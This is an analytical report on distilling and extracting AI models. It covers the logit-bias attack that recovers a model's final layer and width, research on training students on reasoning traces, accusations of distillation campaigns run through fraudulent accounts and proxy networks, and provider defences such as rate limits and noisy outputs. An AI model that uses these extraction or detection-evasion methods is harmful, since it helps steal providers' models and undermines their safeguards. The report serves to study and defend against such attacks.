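The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers, *h*, by a matrix *W* to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. *W* has one row for each token and one column for each number in *h*. If *h* has 1,024 numbers, every list of scores is a combination of the same 1,024 columns, even though each list has tens of thousands of entries. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 lists can find the length of *h*, which is the model's width, by counting the independent directions the lists contain. The attacker can also use these directions to recover *W*, apart from an unknown mixing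 of its columns.

OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only a few leading tokens, but customers could raise any token's score, which let them reveal the hidden probabilities a few at a time. Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole matrix for the small models ada and babbage for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered the width and estimated that extracting the matrix would cost less than $2,000.

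A matrix of this kind is a small part of a large model. GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, has a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the matrix would hold about 618 million of the model's 175 billion numbers, or 0.35 per cent. Nobody can run a model with only its last layer. The calculation also works only because that layer is a single multiplication, unlike the layers beneath it.

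Carlini and colleagues told the companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. OpenAI, for example, stopped customers from using the bonus to expose hidden probabilities. These changes made little difference to most customers. Imitation is harder for providers to prevent, because it works with the ordinary text that customers pay for.

### From chat answers to reasoning traces

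Early research suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover heavily. As Lu puts it, a student model can pick up its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would do better to improve their base models than to imitate proprietary ones.

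Two years later, *s1* (2025), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, seemed to show the opposite. They chose 1,000 hard questions, collected reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model on them. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 27 to 50 per cent, and to 57 per cent when they made it think for longer. Training on their full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain.

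The two results are compatible because the studies used different students, data and tests. The base model for *s1* already solved 84 per cent of the problems on an easier maths test, so it probably had most of the knowledge it needed and learned from the traces to spend longer applying it. The 2023 students were smaller and weaker, and they learned from short chat answers without any working. Gudibande and colleagues also tested broad factual knowledge, which a model mostly acquires in its initial training, but they found that imitation worked much better for a single narrow task with plenty of matching examples.

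A thousand examples are not always enough. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a set of reasoning traces. Each time, they changed a single step, such as the source of questions or the choice of teacher, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same student, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They tested it on maths, programming and science. Scores generally rose as the data increased from 316 to 31,600 examples, and the team eventually scaled the dataset up to 1.2 million.

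The final model averaged 55 per cent across twelve tests, compared with 24 per cent for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. On the 2025 AIME, the score rose from 8 to 53 per cent. Small, carefully chosen training sets, including a later version of the *s1* data, improved this student model much less than 1.2 million examples did. A small model seems to need far more training examples than a large one that can already nearly do the task.

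Even 1.2 million examples would cost only about $120,000 if each contained 10,000 tokens and the teacher's owner charged $10 per million tokens. That is a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. But Guha and colleagues used open-weight teachers, which show their full reasoning, while leading closed models mostly don't.

### When the provider hides the traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes the experiment on coding and defensive security tasks in which student models trained on exact traces beat those trained on summaries. O'Shei reports only which group did better after the light round of reinforcement learning, so a policymaker can't judge from this result whether hiding the traces sets a rival back by weeks of work or by a whole generation of models.

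*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage of full traces can disappear with more training. The researchers trained small student models on maths problems, some with a teacher's full traces and others with approximate reasoning reconstructed from summaries and final answers. With an open-weight teacher, whose real traces were available for comparison, the students with full traces were ahead after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, there was essentially no gap on the harder tests, and both groups were well ahead of a student that had only reinforcement learning.

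Javaheri and colleagues got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. They reported their findings to the providers, who agreed to publication. They argue that the student needs only reasoning good enough to let it solve harder problems some of the time, not the teacher's actual reasoning, because reinforcement learning can then make those successes more reliable.

Both this result and OpenAI's could be correct. Exact traces may give an early advantage that lasts through a light round of reinforcement learning but shrinks during a longer one. The tasks also differ. Each step of a security investigation may depend on details that a summary leaves out, while a competent model can often fill in the missing algebra in a proof. OpenAI has an interest in showing that traces are worth hiding, but the student models in the Oxford-led study had at most 3 billion parameters,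 so the gap might not close in the same way for a model hundreds of times larger.

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) provide the strongest evidence that summaries are enough for software agents. They trained student models on the actions a teacher model took during long tasks, leaving the students' reasoning empty during training. A second term in the loss limited how far the students' behaviour could move from the original. When later allowed to reason, the students did so in their own style but acted more like the teacher.

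A 4-billion-parameter student trained only on the actions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen teacher improved from 7 to 18 per cent on AppWorld, which tests agents on tasks in everyday apps. A 32-billion-parameter student improved from 12 to 25 per cent. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised the smaller student's score to 35 per cent. With a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller student reached 48 per cent using only the teacher's visible outputs and the reasoning summaries its API returns. It also improved from 3 to 28 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs.

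These students still failed more than half of the tasks, so they were not substitutes for a leading model. But their gains were large enough to cast doubt on Lambert's claim that outputs without the reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on. An agent's actions are also difficult to hide, because a customer who uses an agent to fix a program needs to receive the fix.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes copying less important

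Lambert argues that distillation contributes less to a finished model as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested part of this argument by training models on the same maths questions in different ways. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, which supports both Lambert and Millidge.

However, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, which fits the cold-start argument. Reinforcement learning did more to improve single-attempt accuracy, while distillation did more to raise the chance of at least one success in many attempts, which later reinforcement learning builds on.

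*OPDSearch+* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that answer questions with a search engine. A 3-billion-parameter student learned first from a teacher with no special training in search, and then by reinforcement learning. It scored 13.1 per cent higher on one set of questions and 8.5 per cent higher on another than earlier models of its size that had used reinforcement learning without a teacher. The first stage used the teacher's probabilities, which a distiller using an API would mostly not have.

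Copying can remain valuable even if Lambert is right that fine-tuning accounts for a shrinking share of the final score. In these experiments, later training added to the benefit of a good start. The share may also depend on model size. The *OpenThoughts* model used fine-tuning alone and still averaged slightly more than comparable 7-billion-parameter models that had gone through reinforcement learning. Those models averaged between 52 and 53 per cent. Nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of a leading model, which is the scale Lambert is talking about.

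The growth of on-policy distillation also makes it harder to tell how much ability passes through a model's answers. Lambert mentions it as one more step between the copied examples and the finished model. It works best when a developer has its own specialist models to distill from, so a rival that adopts it has to do more of the work itself. But the rival can use copied examples to train those specialists.

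### Whether the best model is the best teacher

Lambert's other claim, that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, has good support. Guha and colleagues compared two open-weight reasoning models as teachers. DeepSeek-R1 was stronger overall, beating Alibaba's QwQ-32B by 9 points on one programming test and by 23 on a science test. Yet models trained on QwQ-32B's answers averaged about 2 points higher than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's when the training data was code, and 2.6 points higher when it was maths. Models trained on the answers of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored more than 10 points below both groups.

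Ma and colleagues found a worse failure when they replaced their own maths specialist as the teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at maths, and kept everything else the same. The student then averaged about 49 per cent on the 2025 and 2026 AIME, compared with 58 per cent under the original specialist and 50 per cent before this training. With another version of the loss, which used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the student solved less than 1 per cent of the problems.

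The large model wrote too differently from the student to teach it well. At the start, its probabilities were about five times further from the student's than the specialist's were, so it assigned low probability to most of what the student wrote. The student therefore got a lot of feedback on what not to write and little on what would work better. The specialist, which was trained from the same starting model as the student, didn't have this problem.

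Fine-tuning on another model's text can have a similar effect. *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which half the training examples were labeled "mode A" and half "mode B". The student became worse only under mode B, where it had picked up habits that matched the fine-tuning data but hurt its performance. The loss of ability therefore comes at least partly from these habits, which may be why later reinforcement learning can repair it.

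Lambert's "often" seems about right, because a stronger teacher does sometimes help. In *CoT-Proxy*, when both teachers supplied summaries, the same small student reached 48 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna and 35 per cent with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Luna, the closed model, was probably more capable, but its summaries may simply have been more informative.

If a modest open-weight model is often as good a teacher as the best closed one, guarding the closed model's interface protects less than its owner might hope. Ma and colleagues generated some of their initial training data with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The closed model matters most for skills that no open model has yet.

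### What the student has to bring

A distiller needs a good base model for the answers to be much use. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested this for financial reasoning at CTGT, a company that sells AI models to financial firms. They trained American open-weight models on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the students improved. But a model trained on its own outputs reached the same score, so in this case the stronger teacher added nothing the student couldn't have produced itself.

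In the same experiment, the DeepSeek model was 45 points more censored on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched control questions. Its students were no more censored than the American models they started from. This isn't surprising, because the training data was about finance, but it fits the worry that a student trained on ordinary answers won't pick up its teacher's refusals.

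Anyone can download a strong base model, so computing power is the larger obstacle. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's ability depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can obtain and partly on the computing power available to train on them. Fine-tuning on a thousand traces takes little computing power, but reinforcement learning takes much more. Javaheri and colleagues couldn't run reinforcement learning on models above 3 billion parameters, even with time on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research.

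The distiller also has to know what to ask. Lambert says developers have typically fine-tuned on about a million prompts, and getting them is now often the hardest part, particularly when each prompt needs a software environment in which the model can practise later. The choice of questions also mattered in the *OpenThoughts* experiments, where students trained on the best set of programming questions averaged 17 points more than those trained on the worst, with the same teacher answering both. Discarding doubtful answers made no significant difference.

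A teacher model can supply some of the missing prompts. In several of Guha and colleagues' comparisons, questions written by language models did about as well as questions written by people, and asking for 16 answers to each question made a limited supply of questions go further. The practice environments that Millidge considers the real bottleneck are harder to get from a model.

A student model can learn from relatively few of another model's answers how to work through problems it can already nearly solve. This includes writing out the steps of a proof, choosing the next action in a software task, and probably much of what an agent does in routine security work. Broad knowledge is much harder to transfer because the distiller would have to ask about everything. Reliability on long tasks is also much harder to transfer because the student mostly has to learn it from its own mistakes. A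 laboratory with its own base model, computing power and practice environments can therefore turn a modest number of answers into a large gain, while a small group that downloads a base model and buys some answers can expect a narrow improvement.

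## How much Chinese developers have gained from American models' outputs

The Chinese developers that American companies accuse of copying are well placed to benefit from it, but it is hard to find out how much they have gained. The American companies can count the queries they received, but they can't see how the answers were used.

### What the accusers report

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning around the time R1 came out in January 2025. According to Just Security, OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google complained of a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini.

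Anthropic gave the first detailed breakdown in February 2026, attributing more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme and write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted those replies to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

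Anthropic says it is highly confident about who ran each campaign. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and found that the timing of the largest campaign fitted MiniMax's product plans. The post describes these methods but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution themselves.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is some evidence against Lambert's view that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. But switching takes little more than changing a model's name in a program, so MiniMax may only have been testing whether the new model's answers were better.

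The largest campaign Anthropic has reported came that spring. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter from Anthropic to two US senators. In it, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of making more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account averaged only about 26 a day, which a busy programmer might also make. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

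In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot had released its latest model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. China's commerce ministry flatly denied the charge in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA went much further than any company had. They claim that six Chinese developers have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They also list the models each company allegedly used. StepFun, for example, allegedly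 used several Claude and GPT models to improve the coding skills of its Step 4 model. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.AI, allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

On 30 September OpenAI reported the attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Johnson, OpenAI noticed a little activity on 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. The operation was tiny compared with the campaigns against Claude, but a successful prompt could yield a full reasoning trace, and the *s1* experiment produced a large improvement in maths with only 1,000 traces. Most of the activity came after the release of Kimi K3, so at best it could have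 helped a later model.

Chinese researchers have also described their use of American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

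These papers leave little doubt that the practice is real and fairly open, but the projects they describe are modest. As late as February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan were using GPT-4o, by then almost two years old, to write plans that taught a small model to coordinate several software agents. The papers don't show how much a leading Chinese model has gained from American ones.

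### What 13 million exchanges amount to

An exchange can be a one-line question or a request to repair a large program, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student could learn. Lambert, writing for Interconnects, suggested a range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The costs in the table below assume Anthropic's long-standing list prices for its mid-range Sonnet models, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The lowest cost would apply if the model read nearly all the tokens, and the highest if it wrote nearly all of them.

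| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude, as Anthropic counts them | Tokens | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | $4,500 to $56,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | $100,000 to $1.3 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | $390,000 to $4.9 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | $860,000 to $10.8 million |

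The real bills were probably lower. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

MiniMax's 130 to 325 billion tokens would be a very large amount of fine-tuning data. Lambert's institute fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on 20 billion tokens, so MiniMax would have collected between 6 and 16 times as much. Lambert thinks that a set ten times the size of Olmo's would be quite reasonable, and that data on this scale could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

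MiniMax's exchanges with Claude contain little text compared with a model's initial training data. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, its 2025 family of open models. The exchanges would come to between 1 and 2 per cent of the first figure and less than 1 per cent of the second. MiniMax therefore can't have got most of its model's general knowledge from Claude, but it could have got a large part of the examples used to train the model to work as a programming agent.

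The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" is roughly right, an exchange averaged about 1,000 tokens. MiniMax would then have collected about 13 billion tokens, fewer than in Olmo's fine-tuning set, for less than $200,000. But Anthropic later said it had turned away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic, which fits the higher figures better.

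The same passages may also appear in dozens of exchanges, because a programming agent usually sends the whole conversation so far with each new request. Even if every exchange did contain 25,000 tokens, the distinct text could be a small fraction of the total.

The smallest campaign shows that the content of the exchanges matters as well as their volume. Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and suspects that a small team was experimenting without most of the company knowing. Yet the table lists up to 3.8 billion tokens for DeepSeek, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. Lambert is still probably right about DeepSeek, because many of the exchanges were requests for grades or for politically safe replies, and DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model of its own.

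### The models DeepSeek allegedly used

The agencies' most specific claim is that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled data from twelve American models to train "their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, followed by several updated versions of both. To check the claim's timing, the table below lists each American model's release date alongside the first DeepSeek version released after it.

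| American model on the agencies' list | Release | Next DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if these are GPT-4.1 mini and nano | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
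| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Of the twelve models the agencies name, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1. OpenAI never sold a model called GPT-4 Mini, but if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini, which came out in July 2024, then three were available. At least nine of the twelve therefore can't have contributed to the releases that made DeepSeek famous.

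Including the later versions only partly helps the agencies' case. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews for R1-0528. It would have had six days to use Claude Sonnet 4 for the same release and two weeks to use GPT-5 for V3.1, which is hardly enough time to collect data, train on it and test the result. DeepSeek could have used all twelve only for V3.2, in December 2025. V3.2, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were all released well after the period the agencies give.

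The agencies may have been careless with the end date and used "R1 and V3" for everything DeepSeek made in 2025. They may also have good intelligence that they can't publish. If so, DeepSeek kept collecting American outputs through most of the year, which is plausible. But then we would learn very little from the list about the original R1, the model central to the argument over whether a Chinese company had caught up cheaply.

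The list also omits OpenAI's o1, which came out in preview in September 2024. It was the obvious teacher for a Chinese reasoning model, and the Shanghai researchers used it that November. GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't write long reasoning traces before answering, so the agencies name no available model from which DeepSeek could have copied R1's most important skill. DeepSeek also trained a separate version by reinforcement learning alone, which is further evidence that it could produce reasoning without such a teacher.

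The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure covers only V3's final training run, and DeepSeek says in its technical report that it excludes earlier research and experiments. But adding the price of the distilled data would barely change the total. Even 20 billion tokens, as many as in Olmo's fine-tuning set, would cost $300,000 at $15 per million. The objection is stronger if "true cost" means what the American companies spent on developing the teacher models, which API bills don't reflect.

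The lists for other companies have similar problems. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2, so it can only have helped with an update. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but using either is not a sign that Moonshot was stealing capabilities from frontier models.

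The agencies also allege that MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and check the company's internal software. A Chinese developer can gain a good deal from using an American model as a tool, as other software companies do, without distilling it.

### Whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable

According to the agencies, Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable's outputs probably had no effect on K3 because Fable was too new when Moonshot was finishing the model, though they could help train future Chinese models.

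Export restrictions shortened the time Moonshot had to collect Fable's outputs. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, and that Anthropic responded by disabling them worldwide. Kimi K3 came out 34 days later, on 16 July. Outside researchers were testing Fable 5 again in July, but answers collected then would have come very late for K3, so Moonshot must have gathered most of any useful Fable data before the June shutdown.

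This makes a large contribution unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Fable couldn't have influenced the initial training, which takes months, but it could have influenced the fine-tuning, which happens towards the end. MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model suggests that a company with working accounts and a stock of prompts can start collecting outputs within a day. A few weeks might be enough to add some training examples for a skill where K3 was weak, but would not be enough to retrain the model on a new teacher's outputs and then repeat the reinforcement learning that Lambert considers more important.

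There is better evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning of Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with that of Claude Opus 4.8. On one physics problem, K3 was given the opening of Claude's reasoning and produced an answer that began with the same heading and almost the same words as Claude's. The comparison used Opus, not Fable, so it doesn't support the agencies' specific claim. K3 and Claude may also have been following a standard way of explaining the problem, and supplying Claude's opening words would have pushed K3 towards a similar answer.

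Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's text, in which Claude's name regularly appears. This is good evidence that the models were trained on some of Claude's text, but poor evidence that they depend on it, because a model can pick up a name from a tiny part of its training data.

Several close observers think distillation explains only part of K3's performance. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi, unlike Lambert, suspects that much of the Claude data came from Fable, but he considers distillation nowhere near the whole explanation. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Zvi thinks its practical performance may be about what one would expect from a Kimi model that large. According to Lawfare, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't think distillation could explain away K3's performance. Ball's opinion deserves some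 extra weight because OpenAI is one of the accusers and would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

### Why the gap narrowed

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The White House had made a more limited claim in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged that copying doesn't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

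The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of the gap between American and Chinese models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives approximate values read from the index's chart. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023. The lead fell to about 3 points by January 2025, when R1 came out, and rose to about 9 by November. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

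These numbers don't fit well with the claim that the reported campaigns were the main cause. Most of the narrowing happened before or just as the campaigns began, which the agencies date from "at least late 2024". The gap then grew during 2025, when, according to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun were all distilling. It shrank again in 2026, when Anthropic reported much larger campaigns, but K3's preliminary score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend, according to Zvi. A sudden boost from Fable's answers would probably have put K3 above that trend.

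A defender of the official view could reasonably reply that Chinese developers may have been learning from ChatGPT well before anyone began counting, in which case their trend line would already include the benefits of distillation. Without American outputs, the gap might have grown faster in 2025. The index also measures benchmark performance, and Lambert and Zvi think Chinese models look somewhat better on benchmarks than they are in use. SCSP, which supports stronger action against distillation, warns that convergence doesn't establish causation and that benchmarks can't separate Chinese engineering from copied ability.

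Epoch AI tried to estimate the gain by asking how much computing power distillation saves. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu did together. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a trailing developer needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten, so it would narrow a gap of that size but probably not close it.

Epoch acknowledges that the evidence for these gains is patchy. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba models on R1's outputs, the apparent savings in initial training were several-fold on a graduate-level science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Epoch distrusts such large gains on single tests and prefers broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch treats sixfold as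 an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch assumes were distilled from larger ones, may have several times fewer parameters, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only 56 per cent of direct comparisons.

Most of these examples involve developers with better access than a Chinese company has to Claude. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full traces, but a student model with 32 billion parameters still scored 62 per cent on the science test, against R1's 71.5, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 34. A company working with summaries and fraudulent accounts might save less, although it could save more on a narrow skill such as repairing software.

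Even a threefold saving in computing power would be equivalent to about a year of progress, if better algorithms halve the amount needed every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023. A developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power could compete as if it had nearly a third. A saving of that size would make distillation an important help to Chinese developers, particularly in programming, but hardly the "core" of what they do. The agencies infer that it is the core from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies wanted the data but don't establish that their models would have been poor without it.

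### What would settle the question

The clearest test would be to cut off Chinese developers' access to American models' outputs and see how their next models perform. This test may already be under way, because OpenAI closed one route in July and Anthropic reported in October that its new defences had greatly reduced what distillers could collect. The next Chinese models should fall below their previous trend if the agencies are right, and stay close to it if Lambert is right.

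Several things could make the test misleading. Chinese developers can reuse answers they have already stored, turn to less protected American models, or learn from open models whose makers distilled Claude earlier. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly. The US government also announced further restrictions on chip sales in November 2026, so a slowdown next year could result from those restrictions instead.

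Comparing skills could help to separate the effects of a chip shortage from those of a shortage of Claude's answers. Too few chips should slow Chinese models in almost everything, whereas too few answers from Claude should mainly affect the skills distillers asked about, above all programming and tool use. If those skills fell relative to the rest, that would be good evidence that the outputs had mattered.

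Disclosure of the training data would give a more direct answer. A developer could also take the same base model, repeat only the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without the American outputs, and compare the results. This would avoid the full retraining that makes CNAS's proposed experiment so expensive. Chinese companies have little reason to publish such a comparison while the United States is threatening them with sanctions. Where they release their base models, outside researchers could run a smaller version using Claude outputs bought with Anthropic's permission.

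The American companies could also publish more than counts. Anthropic has records of the text it sent to the suspected accounts, and anyone can download the weights of many of the Chinese models, so Anthropic could check whether a model assigns higher probabilities to those exact answers than to Claude's answers to similar prompts that it never sent outside the company. A clear difference would show that the model was trained on the answers, but measuring how much they helped would still require training a version without them.

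## Whether the serving interface can be guarded without spoiling the service

A provider that wants to stop distillation can turn away suspicious customers, return less of what its model produces, alter the answers so that they are less useful for training another model, or mark them so that it can later recognise a model trained on them. Honest customers use the same interface, so most of these measures make the service worse for them too.

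### Checks on accounts and traffic

A provider can check accounts without changing the answers it gives. It can cap how much each account asks, look for accounts that behave alike, and close those that break its terms. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, showed identical patterns of use and sent their traffic at coordinated times, as if someone were spreading a heavy load across them. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

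A distiller can respond by opening more accounts and making them look more ordinary. According to Just Security, when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests.

Account checks can still reduce the volume a lot. If the cut of 90 to 99 per cent that Anthropic reported in October had applied to MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax would have got between 130,000 and 1.3 million exchanges instead of 13 million. That would be a serious loss for a developer that wants examples of everything, but the *s1* experiment needed only 1,000 traces to improve a model's maths. Account checks therefore probably protect a model's general ability better than any single skill, which is a weakness if the main worry is one dangerous skill.

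Stricter checks also catch more honest customers. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that heavy legitimate use can look much like extraction spread over many accounts, so providers set their detectors cautiously and miss some distillers. Because distillers are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector flags 90 per cent of distillers and 1 per cent of honest customers. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers.

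Wang and colleagues would keep a flagged account open but give it worse data. Where an interface returns a model's scores, their method adds random noise to the scores before they are converted to probabilities. The same noise can ruin one model's answers and hardly affect another's, so they measure it against the gap between a model's two highest scores. They use the ratio *v* = σ²/*S*², where σ² is the variance of the noise and *S* is the median gap. A provider can set a target for flagged accounts, such as 80 per cent of the model's normal accuracy, and calculate the noise needed to reach it. Across more than thirty combinations of model and dataset, the average error in hitting such targets was between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent.

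Wang and colleagues think providers could then flag accounts more readily, because a mistake no longer locks anybody out. But a customer who loses access at least knows it and can complain. In the example above, nearly 10,000 honest customers would get wrong answers more often than usual without warning, and some of them might be using those answers to sort medical records.

### Returning less of what the model produces

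Most leading providers already withhold word probabilities and hide or summarise reasoning traces. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) provides the best comparison of this approach with the alternatives. Jiang had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 10,000 prompts in maths, programming and general conversation, then applied nine versions of three kinds of defence to the stored answers. Jiang trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each resulting set of answers, so any difference between the students came mainly from the defence.

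Removing the reasoning and leaving only the final answer cut the student's maths score from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent but didn't lower its programming score. Jiang's explanation is that a program, unlike a numerical answer such as "42", already contains the reasoning behind it.

Nothing else worked nearly as well. Jiang tested the nine defences on three benchmarks each, and in the other 26 comparisons the student kept at least 93 per cent of its undefended score. When a second model paraphrased the answers as freely as it could, the student scored 69.4 per cent in maths, slightly more than with no defence. Replacing 30 per cent of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 and hardly affected the maths or programming scores. That wouldn't have stopped the distiller, and no company could sell a service that deliberately gave its customers wrong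 answers so often.

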